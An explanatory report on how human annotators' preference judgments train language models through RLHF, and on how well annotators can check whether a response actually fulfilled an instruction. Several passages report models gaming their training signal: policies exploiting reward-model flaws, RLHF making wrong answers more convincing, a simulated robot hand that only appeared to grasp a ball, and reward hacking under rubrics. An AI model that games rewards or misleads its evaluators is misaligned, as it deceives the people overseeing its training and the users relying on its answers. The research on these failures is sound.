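# How well human annotators can verify that an AI system did what it was asked

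## How people's judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can choose between two answers. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the stage that turns a model built to continue text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The judgments come from annotators, workers paid by a developer or its contractor.

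Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives as a core intuition behind training on human judgments that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plainly true of a limerick but less clear for a summary of a forty-page contract, since an annotator who has not read the contract can tell only which summary looks better.

### From a choice to a score

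The standard recipe, as described in the RLHF Book, dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model and has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a base model on example questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. Annotators then judge which of two responses to the same instruction is better, and developers use these preference comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict annotators' judgments. Finally, developers train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

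Suppose the instruction is to summarise a lease in 200 words and list every fee the tenant must pay. The policy produces two responses. Response A lists five fees in a neat table, and Response B lists all six in a plain paragraph. An annotator reads both side by side and picks A. Annotators usually mark their choice on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but Lambert reports that the developers reduced the rating to a binary signal before training the reward model on it. The reward model receives only the label "A over B", without the annotator's reasons. The label means that the annotator preferred A, not that A is correct, and both responses in a comparison may be wrong.

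The reward model is itself a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, which developers adapt to output a single number r for any response. To get from choices to numbers they use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Solving for the difference in scores gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. If annotators prefer A 75% of the time, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they split evenly, it is zero. Only differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

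A developer rarely collects enough votes on one pair of responses to measure a rate such as 75%. The reward model estimates the rate from many pairs that share features, so if annotators tend to pick tables over paragraphs, responses with tables get higher scores. Each score combines helpfulness, honesty and tidy formatting into one number. In the lease example, the response that leaves out a fee scores 1.1 higher, and a developer can't tell why from the score.

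In the third step, the policy generates several responses to each of a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since otherwise the policy tends to learn responses that score well only because of flaws in the reward model.

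Human annotators don't grade the responses in this loop because it would take them too long. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that a small open-weight model could grade 96,000 responses in about 14 hours on one H100 processor. A person spending five minutes on each would need 8,000 hours.

### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The true reward, R*, is whether the policy did the task. The human reward is a time-limited annotator's judgment of whether it did. The training reward is the automatic score the policy learns to raise, here the output of the reward model.

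The human reward differs from the true reward whenever a judgment would take more time, knowledge or evidence than the annotator has. For example, an annotator has to read the lease to count its fees. Experts with no time limit could come much closer to the true reward, but they cost too much to judge as many responses as training requires.

The training reward can differ from the human reward for another reason. The reward model was trained on a finite set of comparisons between responses from an earlier version of the policy. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike anything in that set, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. Developers therefore prefer to collect comparisons repeatedly, using responses from the current family of models. Meta collected data in 14 stages for Llama 2.

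People can catch failures that come from a gap between the reward model and human judgment. If the policy learns to produce a string of gibberish that the reward model scores highly, anyone who reads the output will reject it. A gap between human judgment and the true reward is harder to notice, because the people who would have to notice it are the ones being fooled. In a classic example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only looked to the people watching as if it was gripping the ball.

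A useful measure of such failures is the false positive rate, the share of wrong or unfulfilled responses that annotators accept as right. It can differ greatly from the overall error rate. If 80 of 100 responses are right, an annotator who approves all of them has an error rate of 20% but a false positive rate of 100%. The false positive rate matters a great deal for training because every failure that annotators accept is rewarded.

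How much harm an error does also depends on whether annotators share it. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of misjudging a response, independently of the others. A majority vote of three gets it wrong about 22% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 8%, so hiring more annotators reduces this random error. Now suppose the response contains an invented citation so plausible that each annotator has a 70% chance of accepting it. A majority vote of three accepts it 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 92%. This error is systematic, meaning that annotators tend to make the same mistake, and hiring more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely.

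Random errors and shared biases also have different effects in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose annotators prefer the better of two responses 80% of the time, but accidental clicks flip one label in ten at random. The recorded rate falls to 74% and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but the better response still gets the higher reward. If most annotators share a preference for the worse response, the gap changes sign and training pushes the policy toward that response.

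Experiments show that systematic errors in a training signal can do more harm than random ones. They used automatic checkers, whose errors researchers can control exactly, so applying the results to human annotators is an inference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random error slowed training but did not much change where it ended, while some systematic false positives left the policy stuck at a lower level and one drove its reward to near zero. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), where a model supplied its own rewards, wrongly accepting bad answers did far more damage than wrongly rejecting good ones, even when the total error was the same. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, adds that a systematic error behaves much like noise if the policy cannot turn it into a reward, so a blind spot that annotators share is harmful mainly when the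 policy can exploit it.

### Who the annotators are, and how long they have

Annotators range from people earning little more than the minimum wage to practising physicians. The fullest recent account of the lower-paid annotators in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study carried out between April and July 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The 160 data workers surveyed reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Their jobs included rating search results and moderating content as well as judging model responses. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted discontented workers, so the study's percentages are better read as signs of common conditions than as estimates for the whole workforce.

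Experts are paid much more than other annotators. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS, 2026, in Swedish) cites hourly rates from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories: $12 to $25 for simple tasks, $31 for the average AI trainer, and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Recruiters have offered a civil rights attorney as much as $400 an hour, according to Bloomberg reporting in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. Some of these are advertised rates, and recruiters have an incentive to advertise the high ones.

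Time limits affect what an annotator can check more than pay rates do. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects called this target "the almighty driver." Another described fact-checking all day at five minutes a task. A former worker for the platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on items as long as an essay. Some platforms also withhold pay for work that runs over the limit, so an annotator who stops to look up a doubtful claim can lose pay.

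Expertise does not exempt annotators from time pressure. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a 2026 feature on better-paid annotators, follows a communications specialist whose client, a leading AI laboratory, sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns, while the scoring rubrics kept changing.

Annotators are sometimes assigned tasks they aren't trained to judge. In the union survey, only 13% of respondents said they never received assignments for which they lacked adequate training. Google used to encourage annotators to skip specialised responses outside their expertise, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 it began encouraging them to judge the parts they understood. An annotator following that advice can grade the writing in a response about drug interactions without checking the pharmacology, and the resulting label looks the same as one from an annotator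 who checked both.

How much annotators know about the requester's purpose depends on the set-up. In Anthropic's early interface, annotators held the conversation with the model themselves, so they knew what they wanted from it. Users of Arena, a public site for comparing models, likewise judge answers to their own questions. But developers sometimes have different people write the prompts and compare the responses. There is a good reason for this, since people who wrote a prompt may favour the response that flatters their own views, but it means the annotator has to guess what a stranger needed the answer for. Laboratories seldom publish whether their annotators can search the web, open the documents that a response cites or run its code.

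### What else goes into training in 2026

Human comparisons no longer supply the whole signal. For mathematics and code, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests. For open-ended work, they increasingly use a rubric, a list of separate criteria against which a model grader (another language model) scores each response. Plesner and colleagues, several of whom work for the data vendor Handshake AI, give the usual formula for the score. It is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets, including negative weights for faults, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the lease rubric gives 5 points for listing all six fees, 3 for staying within 200 words and −4 for inventing a fee. A response of the right length that omits one fee and invents none scores 3/8, or 0.375. The score reflects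 the omission that the annotator missed, but only if the person who wrote the rubric had read the lease.

Developers combine these signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a single reward built from rubric scores, an overall judgment and checks in code, and cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training draws on similar signals. People's judgments enter such systems indirectly. Contractors write scoring guides that laboratories use both to train and to evaluate models, as a columnist describes in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). People's comparisons can also train a model to write rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), this model earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report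 that people preferred above the one they rejected, and its rubrics then score a second model's reports. If people preferred the wrong report, their mistake passes through the first model to the second. The resulting score is still a stand-in for the true reward, a point that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes about rubrics in general.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.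 The index changed its indicators and added companies in between, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the 2025 average is clearly low. Confidentiality agreements also cover many of the contractors, so much of the public evidence on minutes per task comes from workers who would speak only anonymously.

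## What it takes to verify that an instruction was fulfilled

A preference label shows which response fulfilled the instruction only if the annotator checked the evidence that would reveal a failure. For many requirements, that evidence is outside the response.

### What fulfilment requires

A response fulfils an instruction if it meets every stated requirement, makes only true claims, and serves the purpose of the request. It shows surface compliance if it has the visible signs of fulfilment, such as the requested format, topic and tone. Annotators have good reason to look for surface compliance because responses that fulfil an instruction usually show it, but responses that don't fulfil the instruction can show it just as well.

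*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a set of 1,000 programming tasks with about seven requirements each, gives an example in which a developer asks for a program that registers new users, rejects malformed email addresses and passwords shorter than 12 characters, and stores passwords only in a scrambled form. The model's code uses the requested libraries, runs without errors and registers users, but it accepts any password and stores it as plain text. Someone who tried it once with a valid password would see it work and could miss both failures.

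Verification means checking a requirement against evidence that could show it unmet. A simple test is to ask what the annotator would have seen if the requirement had been unmet. If the answer is "the same thing", the annotator has found the response plausible but has not verified it. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

odds after checking = odds before × P(evidence if met) / P(evidence if unmet)

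Suppose two in three summaries of a contract list every deadline, so the odds that a given summary is complete are 2 to 1. A tidy list of deadlines is equally common in complete and incomplete summaries, so seeing one doesn't change the odds. If the annotator reads the whole contract and finds nothing missing, the odds do change. That would happen with nearly every complete summary, but with perhaps one in twenty incomplete ones, when the annotator overlooks the gap. This result is therefore about 20 times as likely with a complete summary, which raises the odds to about 40 to 1.

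For someone who knows the field, a claim's plausibility is some evidence that it is correct. A property lawyer would question a sentence that gave every tenant an unrestricted right to sublet. But even an expert can miss an error that fits their expectations.

An instruction is also fulfilled only if every requirement is met, which happens much less often than the share of requirements met would suggest. In tests by Gunnu and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, met 92.4% of the requirements in an average task but met all of them in only 65.6% of tasks. If failures were independent, a model meeting requirements at that rate would meet all seven in a seven-requirement task about 58% of the time, so the failures cluster somewhat. A model judged the results, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy.

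Newer models show the same gap. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) had models write about short videos under several constraints at once, such as a word limit, a tone and a list of things to mention. GPT-5.4 satisfied 87% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 52% of the instructions. Three quarters of its failed responses broke exactly one constraint. An annotator judging a strong model is therefore often looking for one fault in an otherwise correct response.

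Some instructions can't be fulfilled as written. For example, a lease's forty deadlines may not fit into 200 words, and the best a model can do is point out the conflict. Xu and colleagues gave ten models 100 instructions with contradictory requirements, and only 60 of the 1,000 responses mentioned a conflict. Of the 152 well-formed responses they examined more closely, 60.5% satisfied a convenient part of the instruction and overlooked or broke the rest. Such a response will look compliant to an annotator who also misses the contradiction.

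### A lease and seven checks

Suppose a tenant gives an AI model a 28-page lease with a four-page annex. She asks for a plain-language summary of under 200 words that includes every deadline and an exact quotation of the break clause, which lets her end the lease early. She also asks the model to read the annex, and she wants to know whether she can leave in March.

The lease began in January 2026 and she is writing in November. The break clause lets her leave at the end of any month after the first twelve, with three months' written notice. The annex extends the twelve months to eighteen, which rules out March. It also contains the last of the five deadlines, which is to book a check-out inspection at least 14 days before she leaves.

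The response is 170 words long and reads well. It quotes the break clause exactly and lists four deadlines. According to the response, she may sublet if she informs the landlord, but the lease requires the landlord's written consent. The response doesn't mention March. The times below are illustrative guesses at how long a careful annotator would take.

| Requirement | What the annotator must open | Illustrative time | Verdict |
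|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | The response and a word counter | 10 seconds | Met |
| Plain language | The response | 1 minute | Met |
| Break clause quoted exactly | The break clause in the lease | 2 minutes | Met |
| Every deadline | The whole lease and the annex | 30 minutes | Unmet: four of five |
| Rules stated correctly | The clause behind each statement | 8 minutes | Unmet: subletting is wrong |
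| Annex read | A log of what the model opened | 2 minutes, if there is a log | Unknown |
| Can she leave in March? | The break clause, the annex and a calendar | 5 minutes | Unmet: no answer |

The checks take about 48 minutes in total. Some annotators described a five-minute limit, which is enough time for only the first three rows. Those are the three requirements that the response meets, so an annotator who worked down the table and stopped at the limit would verify them correctly but still approve a response that doesn't meet the tenant's needs.

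The missing deadline takes longest to find because nothing in the response marks the gap. The annotator has to go through the lease, list its deadlines and compare that list with the response. The subletting error is quicker to check because the annotator can trace a specific sentence back to a clause. An annotator who still remembers the question needs only seconds to notice that March is absent. The five minutes in the table are for working out the right answer, which the annotator would need if the response had given an answer to check.

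The exact quotation makes things worse for the tenant here. A reader who sees only the break clause would conclude that she can leave at the end of March if she gives notice by the end of December. That conclusion is wrong because of a sentence in the annex.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scoring method that accounts for such links. Each of the 1,150 instructions in its test set, ComplexBench, comes with yes-or-no questions, some of which depend on others. If a response fails a step, every question that depends on that step also gets a "no". In the lease case, the March question would depend on the annex, so a response that ignored the annex and said "yes, you can leave" would get no credit for having answered.

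### Where the evidence lies

An annotator can check some requirements from the response alone. Checking a word limit, a bulleted list or a required opening phrase takes only counting or matching, which a program does better than a person or a model. When Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on such checks for ComplexBench, it agreed with human annotators on 82% of them by itself and on 95% once they added rules in code. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but Xu and colleagues still used a program to count words in 2026. Tone and plain language require judgment, but the annotator can still assess them without consulting another document.

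Only a small part of most instructions is as easy to check as a word count. In the ComplexBench sample, rules could answer 17% of the questions. Xu and colleagues define 40 types of constraint. By a count of their glossary, a program can check 7 of them directly and 11 more after a model extracts the target from the instruction. The remaining 22 need a person or model to interpret the response.

An annotator needs sources outside the response to check whether its claims are true. The source for the subletting rule is the lease, but the annotator would need to consult tenancy law or a lawyer to check whether a court would enforce the break clause. A later section covers how often annotators miss factual errors and how much a confident tone adds to the problem.

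An annotator needs the full input to judge whether a response is complete. A summary can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is true, so checking each sentence against the lease would not reveal the missing inspection deadline. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model narrates a video of a bicycle ride in the requested lowercase and with the requested closing line, but it describes meeting one skunk when the video shows several. An annotator would have to watch the video to notice the error.

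To judge whether a response serves its purpose, an annotator has to know what the requester wants to do with it. The tenant wants to decide whether to move out, so a summary that doesn't help her decide would fail even if she had never asked about March. Such a requirement is hard to state in a way that two people would apply alike. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) cite an instruction for a questionnaire that is "helpful" to hotel guests and note how hard it is to agree on what "helpful" means.

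Checking whether the model followed a procedure requires a record of what it did. The model could have mentioned the annex without reading all of it, or read every page and written nothing about it. The missing inspection deadline makes it more likely that the model skipped the annex, but doesn't prove it. Only a log would show which pages the system passed to the model, and it still wouldn't show what the model took from them.

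Researchers usually sort requirements by the part of the response they control. Qin and colleagues use content, linguistic, style, format and number, while Wen and colleagues use lexical, format, semantic and utility, the last of which includes factual truth and faithfulness to the input text. Xu and colleagues use format, content, style and structure. None of the three schemes has a category for procedure. These categories suit the study of what models find hard, but they are little help in predicting what an annotator has to consult. "Mention climate change" and "list every deadline" are both content requirements, but an annotator can check the first at a glance and needs half an hour to check the second.

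Designers of instruction-following tests choose requirements that people can judge cleanly. Qin and colleagues wrote the harder half of InFoBench partly to avoid subjective words like "helpful", and kept an instruction only when two experts agreed that its requirements were clear. Gunnu and colleagues dropped requirements that nobody could check objectively. Both choices are sensible for a test of models, but they mean that good results on these tests apply to the requirements that are easier to judge.

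### How well people judge single requirements

When annotators can see the evidence and know what to look for, they agree very well. Xu and colleagues hired three undergraduates from computer science and related fields who had never seen the test set. The researchers trained them and gave them a codebook that defined each type of constraint and showed examples on both sides of the difficult boundaries. The annotators earned $9 an hour and worked independently on 630 single constraints. All three gave the same label in 96.19% of cases, and one disagreed with the other two on the remaining 24 constraints.

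Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since annotators who mostly answer "yes" will often match. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for three or more annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed and chance agreement are both calculated here over pairs of annotators. When one of three annotators dissents, one of the three pairs still agrees, so observed pairwise agreement is 97.5%. Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93. For yes-or-no labels, these two figures imply that chance agreement was about 61% and that the annotators marked roughly three quarters of the constraints as met, so the high agreement did not come from approving everything.

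Cheap and fairly inexperienced annotators achieved this strong result, but the conditions were favourable. The videos in this test set all run for less than two minutes, so an annotator can quickly take in the entire input. Each judgment concerned one constraint, and the codebook had already settled many of the borderline cases.

Older work also supports splitting instructions into parts. Qin and colleagues had three language-technology experts score each response from 1 to 5, then answer yes-or-no questions about the instruction's separate requirements. Any deviation, however small, counted as a "no," so if all ten reviews had to be one sentence long, a single two-sentence review failed that requirement. The experts agreed more on the yes-or-no answers than on the scores, especially for the harder instructions, which had about six requirements each.

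In the lease example, two annotators who found exactly the same faults could give different scores on the five-point scale. A 4 allows for slight errors and missing details, while a 3 is for responses that lack critical details or contain inaccuracies, and the annotators could disagree about whether an inspection deadline is a critical detail. With separate questions, both would answer "no" to "does the summary list every deadline?" The score is the number of requirements met divided by the total number of requirements, so the lease response gets 3 out of 7 if the annex counts as a "no".

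Accuracy also depends on who does the judging. Qin and colleagues compared experts with GPT-4 and with workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The experts were the most accurate but slow and expensive, the Mechanical Turk workers were less accurate, and GPT-4 did well at a much lower cost. Models have improved a great deal since that comparison in January 2024, but it would be risky to assume that the gap between experts and other workers has closed.

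Verdicts on separate requirements also don't reliably predict which response people prefer overall. Wen and colleagues found that their automatic scores for ComplexBench matched human judgments on single questions 88% of the time. They then asked people which of two responses was better overall, with a tie as a third option, and turned the automatic scores into the same kind of choice. Across 500 pairs, agreement fell to 61%, perhaps because people give some requirements more weight than others or respond to qualities that no question covers. A three-way choice is also harder to match than a yes or no, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But reward models learn from the overall choice, which the evidence on single requirements supports least.

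### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement measures how often annotators give the same answer, and it can be very high even when many of those answers are wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 100 lease summaries, 20 exceed the word limit and another 30 are short enough but omit a deadline that appears only in the lease's annex. Three annotators judge whether each summary fulfils the request, but none of them opens an annex. They all reject the 20 long summaries and approve the other 80, so their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1. However, they have approved 30 of the 50 summaries that don't fulfil the request, a false positive rate of 60%.

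The high agreement among Xu and colleagues' three annotators is good evidence that careless and random mistakes were rare. If they made mistakes independently, at the same rate e for every constraint, all three would agree with probability 1 − 3e(1 − e). Their agreement rate of 96.19% would then imply that each had an error rate of about 1.3%. An annotator with that error rate would judge all six requirements of a typical hard instruction correctly about 92% of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show how many mistakes all three shared, because annotators who make the same mistake also agree.

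Measuring annotators' accuracy requires a reference answer that doesn't come from the annotators themselves. Xu and colleagues partly met this requirement by rechecking objective constraints, such as counts and output language, and found no pattern of careless labelling. For all other constraints, they used the majority vote of the three annotators as the reference. They then tested GPT-5 as a grader against the majority vote, and it matched on 88.9% of the constraints. In this test, a grader that caught a fault all three annotators had missed would be marked wrong.

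Researchers usually get an independent answer by planting errors. A researcher who removes a deadline from a correct summary knows that the result is incomplete and can count how many annotators approve it. Researchers can also pay someone to spend the 48 minutes. Both methods cost more than collecting a second opinion, which helps explain why so many data sets come with an agreement figure but no measure of accuracy.

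Agreement figures can also hide differences in how strict annotators are. For *Multi-SFT*, a collection of about 500,000 instructions and responses in five European languages, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) had two annotators grade each response in a sample. The annotators were advanced students or graduates in linguistics and related fields. Some instructions had strict formal rules, such as writing only in lowercase or using the letter "e" in every word. Some annotators accepted small violations of these rules and others did not. They also disagreed about incomplete instructions, such as one that asked how many awards "the actress" had won without naming her. Some marked these as invalid, and others guessed what the writer meant.

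Even so, agreement on this part of the collection ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the language, and it never fell below 0.87 across the whole collection. These figures are high partly because of how agreement was calculated. The annotators used four grades, A to D, where A meant a correct and complete response and B a generally correct one with minor problems such as small omissions or slight inaccuracies. Baiamonte and colleagues merged A and B before calculating agreement, because annotators often chose B in borderline cases and did not separate the two grades consistently. Their statistic, Gwet's AC2, also gives partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights on three grades, two annotators who choose neighbouring grades get three quarters of the credit for a full match.

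These choices are reasonable for checking whether a data set is good enough to train on, where a small flaw does little harm, but they are wrong for testing whether people can tell a complete response from an almost complete one. A better lease summary might get every rule right and tell the tenant she can't leave in March, but still omit the inspection deadline. If one annotator gives it an A because it reads well, and the other reads the annex, finds the gap and gives it a B, the published figure counts them as agreeing.

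## How annotators read and compare responses

Annotators agree almost perfectly when they judge one clearly defined requirement at a time, as three undergraduates did for Xu and colleagues. A preference comparison is harder because the annotator must read an instruction and two whole responses before giving a single verdict. Most data sets keep only the verdict, but since 2025 a few research groups have also recorded how annotators reach it. They have found that annotators read selectively and make fairly unstable choices.

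### What annotators read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked which words annotators looked at by blurring all the text on the screen. Annotators had to move the cursor over the words to reveal them, and the software recorded how long the cursor stayed on each one. Psychologists use this method as a cheap substitute for eye tracking, and it captures skipping and re-reading well.

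The 300 participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each earned $3 for judging ten pairs of responses, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from a data set that Anthropic published in 2022. The responses averaged about 136 words, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items. They told participants to read both responses carefully and decide which was more helpful.

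Participants skipped an average of 15.6 words in the response they chose and 21.7 in the one they rejected, a difference of only about six words. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response but skipped more as they went on, especially in rejected responses. De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. That is plausible, but stopping early could also lead to the rejection, since someone put off by a dull opening may never reach the part that would have changed their mind.

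Annotators re-read something in about half of the trials (54%). They went back to the response they chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which looks like a final confirmation before submitting. Re-reading the prompt would be a better way to check the requirements, but annotators did so in only 26% of trials. The prompts averaged 84 words, so many annotators may have remembered them, though a request with seven requirements would be harder to remember.

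Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.25. With two options that are about equally common, this means two annotators chose the same response about five times in eight. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses. Both groups covered about the same share of the words, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. However, agreement does not show that annotators caught every mistake, because two annotators who both stop reading before the same mistake will also agree.

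Webcam recordings also show that people, on average, give more attention to the early part of a response. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze and cursor of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as they read language models' answers to their questions on topics they had picked from a list. The workers spent longer on the early part when the response was long. Some read steadily to the end, others stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the response at all. The researchers had already dropped 24 of the 83 workers for poor-quality work. Webcams track gaze imprecisely, so these recordings are better evidence about which part of a response people read than about which words.

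Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a worker would prefer. Reward models given only the question and the responses were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used the gaze and cursor records reached 64%. People may simply spend longer on a response because they like it, but the models could still predict little about these choices from the text alone.

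Layout may matter too. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker with 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree. Participants saw the two responses one after the other and rated each before choosing, and they spent longer per word on the responses they rejected. Having to rate a response on its own gives people a reason to read it through, and a poor response may take more effort to follow.

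### When the difference comes at the end

Skipping the end of a response matters most when the end determines whether the response follows the instruction. The last line may contain a required warning, the final item in a list, or a total that has to match the figures above it. Some requirements also depend on the whole text. An annotator checking for a forbidden topic can stop reading as soon as it appears, but has to read everything to confirm that it is absent.

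Suppose two lease summaries are equally good until the last sentence, where one gives the subletting rule correctly and the other gets it wrong. If 60% of annotators read to the end and pick the correct one, while the rest guess, annotators will choose the correct summary 80% of the time.

Suppose the faulty summary has a more inviting opening, so everyone who stops early picks it. Annotators then pick the correct summary only 60% of the time. If fewer than half of them read to the end, they pick the faulty summary more often, and it gets the higher reward.

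These percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. De Langis and colleagues had no independent record of which response in each pair was better, so they could not tell how often skipping the end of a response led annotators to prefer one that didn't do what was asked. A researcher could find out by planting the same error near the beginning of some responses and near the end of others.

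### Choices that people did not make

Records of what annotators read also can't show how much of a comparison they remember. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method from psychology. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many went on to explain a choice they had never made.

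Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each of them to choose the better response in 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After half of the choices, the next page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% of the swaps went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

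One conversation was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the response that explained the connection with Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for undetected swaps. The interval treats the 200 trials as independent, but all 18 detections came from 11 people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

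Language models sorted the explanations by content, and Wu reports a manual check of the results. In 21% of trials, participants cited something found only in the response they had rejected, and Wu calls these explanations "accepted". In 34.5%, they described the response they had originally chosen ("recall"). In another 35.5%, they gave "generic" comments that could fit either response, such as "Good response. I like it". In the remaining 9%, they detected the swap.

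The accepted explanations are the clearest evidence that people adopted the other response as their own choice. The recalled explanations show that participants remembered something from the comparison. These participants may have written from memory without reading the new page, or noticed the swap and not mentioned it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from pupil dilation that people can detect such swaps without reporting them. Wu's results are also consistent with this, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine people described it in the final questionnaire but had never objected during the task. Paid participants may have little reason to object when a page misstates their choice.

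Wu replies that the distinction doesn't matter for training, because annotation platforms record labels but not pupil size. If a platform did mix up its labels, annotators who noticed but said nothing would leave the mistakes in place. But Wu made the swaps after participants had chosen, by which time an ordinary platform would have stored the correct choice. The experiment shows how loosely people can hold a judgment about a short, unfamiliar text, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong or how often people prefer the worse response. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

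### The same comparison three days later

A more direct test of stability is to ask people the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

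Annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model and used only the strong ones.

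This does not mean that a third of the labels were wrong. If an annotator picks the response they usually favour with probability p, and the two choices are independent, then:

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

A result of 68% gives p = 0.8, which means one label in five would go against the annotator's usual preference. This simplified model ignores ties and treats all pairs as equally difficult. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of repetition could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and that range doesn't account for the added uncertainty from having only ten annotators.

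Whether an answer should use personal details is also largely a matter of taste, so someone who changes their mind hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But these participants were judging answers to their own questions, and choices about answers to a stranger's questions could be less stable.

People seem more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the same pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Depending on the aspect of similarity, they gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and the average change was at most a third of a point. The sample is tiny, but annotators may be more consistent here because they can judge similarity without deciding what would make one response better.

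Different people also often choose different responses. Participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data 56% of the time in Wu's experiment and 59% of the time in the reading study, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the company's annotators only 63% of the time. Later readers may have lacked the original annotators' knowledge of what each request was for.

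### Do annotators have a preference to report?

Careless work could explain some of this instability, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that there is a more basic problem. RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences and that the task reveals them. Survey researchers have doubted this kind of assumption since 1964, when Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Psychologists later showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

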